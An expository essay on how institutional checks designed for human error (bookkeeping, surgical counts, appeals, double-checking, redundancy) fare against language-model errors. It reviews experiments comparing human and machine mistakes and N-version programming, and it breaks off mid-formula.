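# Checks and balances for automated systems whose errors are unlike human errors

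## How institutions catch human mistakes, and what machines change

A check is a step meant to find or stop a mistake that someone else may have made. Accountants reconcile books, theatre nurses count sponges, editors send manuscripts to referees and courts hear appeals. People designed nearly all of these checks from long experience of how other people go wrong. People get tired, lose their place and skip lines, but they usually know when they are out of their depth.

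Organisations now give a growing share of their work to automated systems, including language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text in response to requests. The usual safeguard is human oversight: arrangements that let people watch, correct, overrule or stop an automated system. Many of these arrangements were first designed to check human work, and they help only if machines make mistakes where the people checking look for them.

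### Four familiar checks and what they take for granted

In double-entry bookkeeping, which Luca Pacioli described in a book printed in Venice in 1494, a clerk records every sum in two places, and the two must agree. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a list of fifty old control mechanisms, offered as illustrations and not as proof that the mechanisms carry over to AI. The paper notes that many errors show up because the books stop balancing. This works when the slip affects only one entry, since a clerk who writes 450 for 540 in one column will probably not do the same in the other. But if he misreads the invoice before he writes anything, both entries carry the wrong sum and the books still balance. When software posts both entries from a single typed figure, they always agree, so their agreement is no evidence that the figure was right.

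Surgical teams count sponges and instruments before closing a patient, on the assumption that people who can lose track of an object during an operation can still count properly at the end of it. In *Retained surgical sponges*, Steelman, Shaw and colleagues (2018) reviewed 319 reports of sponges left in patients, submitted over five years to the Joint Commission, an American hospital accreditor. Staff had done a count in 247 of these cases and recorded it as correct in 199 of those 247 (80.6%). Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show what share of lost sponges counting catches. For that, they cite an earlier estimate that put the count's sensitivity, the share of real cases that a test flags, at 77.2%. The companion measure, specificity, is the share of cases without the problem that a test rightly doesn't flag, which for a sponge count means operations in which nothing was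 left behind.

The commonest potential causes of a lost sponge, according to an earlier risk analysis that they also cite, were distraction, multi-tasking and time pressure, and each of these can spoil the count as easily as it loses the sponge. A radio detector is immune to all of them. Staff used one in nine of the 319 cases and it found the sponge in eight; in six of those eight the manual count had come out correct. (In one case the staff had a correct count and a sounding alarm, and ignored the alarm.)

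Appeal courts depend on somebody noticing an error. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) explains appeals as an efficient way to use what losing parties know, since they were there and often have a good idea of where the judge went wrong, and the higher court has to hear only the cases they bring. But people who know of an error may not have enough reason to appeal. Shavell (2010) points out that a reversal that makes new law may matter a good deal to society and hardly at all to the person who pays for the appeal. Appeals also cannot correct a silent error, which is a wrong output that carries no warning and triggers no review. For example, someone who is refused a loan by a scoring program and never learns which figure it got wrong has no ground for appeal.

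A second signature is the simplest form of redundancy, in which an organisation does or checks a task more than once so that a single failure does not decide the outcome. People often miss their own mistakes, and a second person can catch them if they look afresh. Hospitals often require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises observational studies in which nurses carried out the required check for between about half and almost all of doses. The evidence that the check prevents errors is thin. Of three good-quality studies found by an earlier review, one showed a significant association with fewer errors, one showed none, and one reported only how often nurses complied. Zhao and colleagues mention several reasons why nurses may complete a check without independently verifying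 the medicine. Each nurse may rely on the other, juniors hesitate to question a senior, and in a "primed" check the second nurse merely confirms what the first has said. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes primed checking there as "performative at best". One nurse, asked about a repeated dose, reasoned that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

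Two checkers who look separately will sometimes disagree, and then someone has to settle the matter. Breast-screening programmes, where two specialists may read the same X-ray, call this further human decision arbitration. Some programmes use it only when the two readers disagree, while others use it for every proposed recall of a patient.

### Layers that fail separately

The psychologist James Reason gave the best-known account of how imperfect checks add up to a fairly safe system. Reason (2000) contrasted a person approach, which blames individuals for forgetfulness or inattention, with a system approach, which looks at the conditions people work under and builds defences to avert errors or soften their effects. He pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), uses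 the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include the convention for marking left and right on X-rays, the surgeon's signature on the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and a check of the records and the mark in the operating room.

In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through when holes in every slice line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance. It also reports a survey of 85 people, most of them in health-care policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make a system safer in the model's terms, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers fit the model. An organisation adds a slice when it asks for another signature, and how much this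 helps depends on where the new slice's holes are.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, and 1,000 errors come in. The first checker lets 100 past. If the checkers' failures are independent, meaning that one's failure on a case makes the other's neither more nor less likely, the second catches 90 of those 100 and 10 survive, for a combined miss rate of 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. If the second checker misses exactly the cases that the first missed, all 100 survive and the combined rate is still 10%. In general, the combined rate is 10% multiplied by the chance that the second checker fails on a case *given that the first has failed on it*. That chance is seldom as low as the second checker's overall miss rate, because cases that are hard for one checker are usually hard for the other. Checkers have correlated errors when they fail on the same cases more often than independence would predict.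 If the second checker misses half of what got past the first, 50 errors survive, five times as many as if the failures were independent.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Two nurses who check a dose against the same misprinted chart will both approve it, however carefully they read. For software whose failure could kill astronauts, NASA addresses this by giving verification to a separate team with its own managers and budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise the corresponding worry about AI, writing that "one model checking one model is one witness," a reference to the old legal rule that one witness is no witness.

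### Schneier and Sanders on the pattern of machine errors

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argued in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that AI errors are set apart by their strangeness, not their number or gravity. Most of us can guess fairly well when and where another person will go wrong, and they gave four reasons why.

Human errors tend to come at the edge of someone's knowledge, so a manager can send difficult cases to a senior colleague and approve easy ones with little review. Errors also cluster by topic. A person who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and an auditor who finds one bad entry has reason to check the same clerk's other entries. Errors increase with fatigue and distraction, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. And people who lack knowledge often admit it. Someone who is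 bad at calculus is likely to answer "I don't know" to a calculus question, which warns colleagues before any harm is done.

Language models, on this account, give few such signs of where their errors lie. Their errors are spread more evenly over what they appear to know, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it will state false claims as confidently as true ones. This matters most in work with many steps. A firm that takes business advice from a model has to check that the model can work out what makes a product profitable, and also that it won't make a basic mistake about what money is partway through. A supervisor who decides what to check by difficulty, topic or the worker's own doubts would be relying on signs that no longer point to the errors.

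Schneier and Sanders see two ways forward. The first is for developers to make machine errors more human-like. Developers already use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in effect rewards a model for answers that human raters like, and they could use it to penalise unintelligible mistakes more heavily than intelligible ones. The remaining errors would then be ones that existing checks can catch, even if there were just as many. However, raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice, and an error that looks right to a rater will look right to a reviewer too. The essay does not address this difficulty.

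The other option is to build new checks for the errors that models actually make. Telling a model to double-check its work helps somewhat, but it can also produce a plausible but false justification for a mistake. A user can also ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which no employee would tolerate. This should work well against occasional errors. It should help much less with systematic errors, which recur in every case of a certain kind, because the repeated answers will agree and still be wrong.

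Schneier and Sanders draw a weaker contrast between human and machine errors than their essay's title suggests. Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change a model's answer, but the wording of an opinion poll can similarly affect people's answers. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, perhaps as human readers do. Some of the tricks that get a model to disobey its makers are ordinary confidence tricks, such as pretending to be someone else. Others, such as spelling out a dangerous question in pictures made of keyboard symbols, would fool no human. Schneier and Sanders conclude that institutions should confine AI decision-making to applications that suit its abilities. Their essay offers examples from models of early 2025 and earlier, but no measurements, so experiments are still needed to test whether the two patterns of error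 really differ.

### Copies, volume and fluency

Every copy of a model makes the same errors, which would matter to institutions even if those errors looked exactly like a person's. Auditors have known for decades that computerised systems behave uniformly. *Literary Warrant for Functional Requirement #4a*, a compilation of professional texts, quotes a 1995 auditing guide on the "uniform processing of transactions", meaning that a system given the same instructions treats like transactions alike. American audit rules build on this. *Auditing Standard No. 12*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors who intend to rely on manual controls to test whether staff apply them consistently. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* is less demanding for automated controls, because it lets an auditor test a control once, as a baseline, and keep relying on the result while the program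 stays unchanged. Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, gives three years as the usual interval before a new baseline.

The same uniformity turns a single flaw into a systematic error. *AS 2201* gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts, which stops working once someone begins posting credits. Language models' answers shift with the phrasing of a request, so one successful test is weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary program. Yet copies of one model share whatever blind spots its training left, so twenty copies are less likely to catch one another's mistakes than twenty clerks with different bad habits.

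Output can also exceed what reviewers can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company through a "2x mandate", after which its developers each submitted 1.8 times as many code changes. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share examined by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median human reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. The number of reversed changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, less than the number of changes did, which is somewhat reassuring, but a team reverses a change only when somebody notices a fault in it.

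A count of reviews may miss a decline in reviewers' attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter. Among changes without detectable AI use, the share formally reviewed by someone other than the author held at about 80%. The share was lower for AI-written changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated this gap. However, the number of comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of code fell for every type of change. The paper interprets this as a hint of reduced attention, though cleaner code would produce the same figures.

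Hurried reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it. Fluent prose makes this worse, because polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested that sign on manuscripts from three repositories, using publication in a peer-reviewed venue as an imperfect measure of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in papers written without a language model, but in papers written with one, it often hid a weak contribution. An invented citation is an extreme case. The source does not exist, but the language model supplies a volume, page and year in the correct format, so a reader naturally assumes that somebody looked them up. The paper warns that editors who can no longer screen by style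 may fall back on the author's reputation and institution, and that unknown researchers would then lose much of what they had gained from help with their English.

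## Experiments comparing machine errors with human errors

Several research groups have given people and language models the same tasks and compared their mistakes. The results bear on Schneier and Sanders's claim that machines go wrong where people would not. A model's errors can resemble a person's in more than one way. Both may fail on the same questions, or they may fail on different questions but in the same way, for instance by stopping a step too early. A manager deciding which work to check needs to know which questions the model will get wrong, while a reviewer looking at a wrong answer mainly needs the mistake to be of a kind she can recognise.

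### Everyday cause and effect

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) put 433 short questions about everyday events to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. In another, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader says where Chicago is now. The questions fell into 11 categories and came in two framings, one asking for an outcome and the other for a cause. Each person answered 55 questions.

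People got 71% right on average and had trouble with many of the same kinds of question as the models. Both did well when the soup was on the stove and badly when it was on the table. Both handled compass directions better when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting, although turning around moves neither. Across the 22 combinations of category and framing, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match) with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, favoured the right answer. Agreement on single questions within a category was only moderate, and the other models fitted the human data less well than Gemma 4 12B did.

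The human errors were not just lapses of attention. When people in a second group were asked again about questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes and even wrote justifications for their answers. People were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When there was coffee on the table and the stove was turned on, 79% of them realised that the coffee would get colder, but when the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% realised that the stew would. If these results had come only from a model, they would have looked like good evidence that machines reason strangely.

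To find out why models resembled people, Studdiford and Lupyan studied attention heads, the components of a model that relate each piece of a text to the others. Some heads responded mainly to changes in irrelevant content, such as a mountain in place of a painting, and others to changes in the relation that decides the answer, such as south in place of north. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the resemblance to people, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The researchers conclude that everyday reasoning in people and models relies heavily on matching patterns, though they could test the mechanism only in the models and have only behavioural evidence for people.

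The test favours resemblance between models and people because each question offers two sensible answers. A model cannot give an absurd answer, such as that cabbages eat goats, so it can differ from people only in which questions it gets wrong. The resemblance was also weaker in the strongest models. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but their results tracked human accuracy less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made. The model that matched people best got only 61% right.

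The paper's results describe 46 models and 70 retested people, but its methods section gives 25 and 49. The retest estimate compares questions that people first got right with ones they first got wrong, yet the procedure as described repeated only the wrong ones. The claim that human errors are stable depends on the retest, though the comparison of people with models does not.

### Puzzles with room for strange answers

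In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell, so an answer can be wrong in a huge number of ways.

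The human answers came from an existing collection with more than 1,700 participants. The machine answers came from two models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B ran at high, medium and low reasoning effort. Each of the four resulting configurations attempted 400 puzzles ten times. People solved about 60% of these puzzles on a single attempt. Qwen3.5-27B solved 81%, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 72%, 51% or 25%, depending on reasoning effort.

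To compare errors by kind, LeGris and colleagues represented them as short programs. They took a program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model change a few lines so that the program would give the same wrong answer as a particular person or machine. They kept the altered program only if running it reproduced that answer exactly, and they used the changed lines as a description of the mistake. This worked for 52.5% of people's wrong answers on the 400 puzzles, after some filtering to remove slips in carrying out a rule, and for between 51.5% and 62.8% of the models' wrong answers.

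Among the errors that this method could reproduce, people and models made similar mistakes. Both tended to adopt rules simpler than the correct one, and sometimes settled for a rule that explained only some of the examples. The most common mistake was to base the right operation on the wrong feature. In one puzzle, the solver should colour every shape blue except the least common one, which should be red. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two examples but fails on the third. These mistakes made up 45% of the classified human errors and between 43% and 64% of the models'.

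They then trained three classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations in the altered programs. To make the comparison fair, they used the 56 puzzles on which people and every model configuration had made at least one error. They scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The three classifiers scored between 0.65 and 0.69. Machine errors more often involved added arithmetic, for example, while people more often skipped a single step of drawing or colouring. For the two configurations that were more accurate than people, the scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 and were not reliably above chance.

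People and models tended to fail on different puzzles. Success rates per puzzle correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34 between people and each model configuration, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of configurations. A supervisor who checked only the puzzles she found hard would therefore miss many of the machine's failures, though she would probably recognise those mistakes if she saw them.

This also explains why the strongest models resembled people least in the stove and soup experiment but made the errors that were hardest to tell from human ones here. Studdiford and Lupyan measured *which* questions people and models failed, while the classifiers compared the *form* of wrong answers to puzzles that both had failed. A model can become less like people in which questions it fails even as its wrong answers become more like theirs.

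The evidence that machine and human errors are similar in form is incomplete, because roughly half of all the wrong answers could not be turned into programs with a few edits and so were not given to the classifiers. If machines make bizarre errors, many of them are probably in that half. The stronger configurations also produced fewer wrong answers for training the classifiers (575 from Qwen3.5-27B, against 2,491 from GPT-OSS-120B at low effort), which alone would make it harder for a classifier to do better than chance.

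### Exam answers and machine graders

In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Mao, Xu and colleagues collected 224 written answers by high-school students, 16 to each of 14 mathematics exam problems, and had language models of varying ability write another 224 answers to the same problems. Human experts marked both sets step by step. The team then took the passages that contained errors, 278 from students and 328 from models, and converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.

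The models' errors were closer together than the students', with an average distance to the nearest neighbours of 0.114 compared with 0.176. A statistical procedure for choosing the number of groups sorted the machine errors into 27 tight groups and the human errors into 6 loose ones. The models' wrong steps were also easier for another language model to predict. It gave the most likely part of the next step an average probability of 0.33 in the machine errors and 0.11 in the human errors.

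Some of this is to be expected. A language model will assign a higher probability to another model's text than to a teenager's, and all the machine answers followed a single instruction to write like a student, which may have made them more alike. The student answers were handwritten, so any transcription mistakes that survived checking would make them look more irregular. But Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with embeddings and probes from other model families and found a difference in the same direction.

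Four language models also graded both sets of answers, using the reference solution and marking scheme. All four did worse on the students' answers.

| Machine grader | Exact score: machine answers | Exact score: student answers | Off by two points or more: machine answers | Off by two points or more: student answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6% | 37.7% | 12.8% | 28.7% |
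| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4% | 25.9% | 43.4% | 48.7% |

A second human marked 50 of the student answers without seeing the first marks. The two humans gave the same score in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. Gemini 3 Pro's marks were badly wrong in 64 cases. In 26 of these, it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that the student had not done. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic.

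Simple remedies did little to reduce these errors. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to verify its marking raised its share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. The team also rewrote 72 badly graded answers in a standard style without changing their logic, and 88.9% of them still received a badly wrong score, so untidy presentation was not the main problem. The study used only 14 problems, all in high-school mathematics, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other work. But a school that tested a machine grader only on machine-written answers would probably overestimate how well the grader marks pupils' answers.

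### What "clustered" means

Schneier and Sanders described human errors as clustered by topic and machine errors as spread out. Mao and colleagues found machine errors more tightly clustered than human errors, but this does not show that Schneier and Sanders were wrong, because Mao and colleagues measured how similar the erroneous passages were in meaning and wording. LeGris and colleagues grouped errors by the kind of mistake, whatever the puzzle was about.

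Errors can cluster in one way and scatter in another. Suppose a model sometimes drops a minus sign, as often in geometry as in accounting, and always uses the same confident phrase when it does. Its errors are spread evenly over topics, but they are all of one kind and nearly identical in wording. A student who never learned trigonometry shows the reverse pattern, making many different errors in a single topic. A teacher who knows the student's weak topic can check just the pages that cover it, but to catch the model's errors she would have to check every page for dropped signs.

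None of the three comparisons directly tested whether a model's errors are spread evenly across everything it appears to know. Studdiford and Lupyan's results are some evidence against an even spread, since models did far better in some of the 11 categories than in others. But the subject of a question is often a poor guide to what will go wrong in the answer. According to *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), about 44% of model errors in a group of benchmarks (standard test sets) had little to do with the reasoning the questions were meant to test, and looked more like technical slips, such as a miscalculation, a miscount or a missing element. The mix of errors also differed between models, so a reviewer who has learned one model's typical errors cannot assume that another model makes the same ones.

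Some machine errors may follow a pattern that sorting questions by subject would not reveal. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) traces errors to attention that becomes imprecise when a task contains many similar tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A formula based on this explanation matched the observed error rates in several cases, including some where the prompt spelled out the procedure to follow. If the explanation holds more widely, a supervisor could treat long, repetitive input as a warning sign. Clerks have similar trouble with long columns of near-identical figures, so existing checks may already cover such input.

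Schneier and Sanders also claimed that models give no useful sign of doubt, and here the evidence is more favourable to them. In *CogBattery* (2026), 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) took text versions of 13 standard psychology tests. Their stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's did, and most models always chose the same wager when offered a choice of bets on their answers. Yet the probabilities that the models assigned to their words distinguished right from wrong about as well as people's confidence did. An institution with access to those probabilities could use them to decide which answers to check, but a reader who sees only the text could not.

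The same tests show that models can share a human weakness and still make errors that people usually don't. In the n-back test, a subject watches a sequence and responds whenever an item matches the one a set number of places earlier. People tend to respond wrongly to lures, which match an item in nearly the right place. Models did too, but they also responded to many items that were neither matches nor lures, at a rate 0.257 higher than people's. Larger models were not consistently closer to people.

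### What people expect of a model

Even strange errors would be manageable if people could foresee them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people judge a model's abilities from a few examples. Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions, but users choose what to ask it, partly based on what they have seen it get right. For instance, they may expect a model that can handle college physics to handle elementary mathematics too.

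In their notation, *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers question *x* correctly and 0 otherwise. A conventional test gives each question a fixed weight *p*(*x*) and sums *p*(*x*)*t*(*x*) over all questions. When people choose the questions, the weight becomes *h*(*x*|*f*), the share of use that question *x* receives given what people believe about model *f*. Changing the model then changes both *t* and *h*, so a model that answers more questions correctly can do worse in use.

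They illustrate this with two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each type. She sees that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. She assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good, the 100 extra right answers don't make up for the 100 wrong ones, and she would have been better off with the weaker model.

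To find out how people generalise from a model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would and concentrated on those. People's revisions were regular enough for a fairly small language model to predict. Larger models matched people's expectations better when wrong answers had minor consequences, but worse when the consequences were serious, because people became overconfident about the largest models after seeing a few good answers. The participants judged hypothetical models and did not delegate any work, so this result depends on assumptions about how people's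 beliefs about a model affect their use of it.

Formal forecasts can contain a similar mistake. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) examines forecasts of a model's benchmark score based only on a description of the task. Of the 100 least accurate forecasts, 22% overestimated how well a model's general abilities would carry over to the task, and another 32% underestimated how errors accumulate over several steps.

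In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether models can safely be given tasks that seem easy to people. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They rated each question from 0 to 100 by how often they expected an average person to fail it, and wrote 15 natural phrasings for each task. They counted evasions separately from wrong answers because, after a refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

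Models did worse on questions that people find harder, which gives some support to the practice of sending difficult work to a senior colleague. But users would still have to check answers at almost every level of difficulty. In one example, a model can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92", though it may succeed if the user types the sum as an equation. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty and gained little on easy ones, although it was almost perfect on the easiest science questions. The newer models in the study also evaded fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers.

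Zhou and colleagues found that human supervisors frequently overlooked such wrong answers, including on difficult questions. Co-author Wout Schellaert concluded in a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, that user supervision "is not the solution". *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), by Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, reports something similar from a smaller, more qualitative study. Evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on fluency and structure, and let well-formed wrong answers pass. The tasks and scoring forms changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell how much of this shift came from tiredness.

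The error rates from 2024 are now mostly out of date. Soon after publishing their study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in models too new to be included in it, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked these examples by hand, so the collection shows that the failures still occurred but not how often. By 2026, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were outscoring people on the everyday questions about stoves and soup, and LeGris and colleagues describe the most capable models as close to perfect on ARC puzzles. These results don't show whether people can foresee the remaining errors. Users soon learn what to avoid when failures are frequent, but someone who sees one only every few months has little to learn from and good reason to stop checking.

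### Teaching people where a model fails

If experience teaches people too little, an organisation could try to train them. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used a program to find the kinds of question a model often got wrong, and taught these to users. The training did not improve people's accuracy when they answered questions with a language model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined each stage of the method to find out why.

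The method starts with a set of questions, sorted by whether the model answered them correctly. An automatic procedure then looks for what the incorrectly answered questions have in common and describes it in words, for example "linear equations in one variable". The description becomes a guideline, in this case not to use the model for such equations. Users learn the guideline and practise applying it, and a test then measures whether the training helped.

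The method could have failed at the start, because there may have been no patterns to teach. If a model's errors really were scattered over hundreds of small categories, nobody could memorise them all. Stringham and colleagues used two measures to check whether a group of questions is worth a warning:

- *Coverage* is the number of errors in the group divided by all the model's errors.
- The *error ratio* is the number of errors in the group divided by the number of correct answers in it.

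For example, if a model makes 100 errors, and a group of questions contains 20 of them and 40 correct answers, the group has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5. The model fails on a third of the questions in that group. A good warning needs both measures to be fairly high. A label as broad as "complex problem solving" might cover most of the errors, but people who heeded it would also avoid many questions that the model gets right.

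They set the threshold at an error ratio of 0.5 and looked at 4,900 school mathematics problems already labeled under 49 curriculum standards. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards met the threshold and covered 37.6% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one did, and it covered 11.2%. There were patterns to teach, but most errors fell outside them, especially for the better model. This partly supports Schneier and Sanders on the spread of errors by topic, though the analysis left out one standard with 0% accuracy, which is a clear topical cluster. The choice of threshold also matters. In medicine, an error ratio well below 0.5 might still justify a warning, and for a very accurate model, a lower threshold may be the only way to find any pattern.

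The next stage, describing the failures automatically, was the weakest. The researchers already knew which standards the models failed on, so they could check whether automatic methods rediscovered them. Another language model rated each match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect), and its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. The method from the 2023 experiment, which grouped questions by their embeddings and then described each group, never averaged above 3.25, and a description rated 3 often left out something essential. A much simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and the questions. A trainer who relied on the older method might therefore have taught people vague or misleading warnings.

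Stringham and colleagues also objected to the earlier experiment's measure of success, which was how many questions a person and a model got right together. A user may know that the model is likely to fail on a question and still answer it wrong, because she doesn't know the answer herself. She may even use the model's answer because she has nothing better. Her score would then make it look as if the training had taught her nothing. They proposed measuring anticipation directly, by asking people whether they would use the model for a given question and checking their responses against whether the model gets it right.

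Twenty people judged 20 questions before the training and the same 20 afterwards. Eighteen became better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average gain was large by the usual standard (0.88 standard deviations). Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science gained more on average (0.20) than the others (0.11). The training used the flawed, automatically generated descriptions from the 2023 experiment. Since these still helped people anticipate failures, the choice of measure probably explains a good part of the earlier negative result.

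The training failed badly on some subjects, which the average hides. Accuracy in anticipating errors rose from 0.13 to 0.87 on questions about global facts and from 0.60 to 0.92 on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 0.64 to 0.12 on moral scenarios and from 0.50 to 0.08 on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied warnings to questions that the warnings did not clearly fit. A trained supervisor who did this at work would confidently check the wrong things, which could be worse than checking at random.

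The study was small and had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without training, so some of the gain may come from practice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The team first tried recruiting online, but many participants in the pilot misunderstood the task or gave nonsensical reasons. An employer training ordinary staff might have the same difficulty.

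The descriptions also concerned GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model at the time of the study. An organisation that changes models would have to find the new model's weak spots and retrain its staff. The contrast with GPT-4o suggests that a better model leaves fewer patterns to teach. Even if the training works, someone still has to do the tasks that users have learned not to give the model, and Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help a user who recognises such a task but can't do it herself.

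## Several programs or models doing the same task

Engineers often triple critical hardware so that two working units can outvote a broken one. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write a program from one specification without consulting each other, the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses whatever output the majority produces. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on only about three inputs in a million. Three copies of a single program would not help, because they would all fail on the same inputs, so the method depends on separate teams making different mistakes.

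### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave students at two American universities a specification for a simple anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. They estimated that a million such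 inputs might correspond to about twenty years of operation.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, we would expect only about 126 such inputs. This comparison understates the excess of joint failures, because it counts an input once whether two programs failed on it or eight, as happened on two inputs. The average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with fewer than one if failures had been independent.

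Using programs from different universities did not prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one particular program from California failed every one of those times.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Faults that occurred in only one program included ordinary slips, such as typing *i* where *j* belonged. The shared faults were generally more obscure, and the two that Knight and Leveson describe came from misunderstandings. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers.

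The versions may have shared so many faults because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. The programmers did name similar parts when asked what had given them the most trouble. Another possible explanation is that compilers and tests catch most individual slips but miss shared misconceptions, in which case testing removes just the errors that voting would have caught anyway. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

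The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the most experienced one also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, and advised against using it in life-critical systems until there was more evidence.

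### Why separate programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why isolating the teams isn't enough. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write from a specification. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program picked at random from these fails on input *x*. Two programs picked separately will then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives the joint failure rate E[θ²], and the definition of variance splits this into two parts:

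E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

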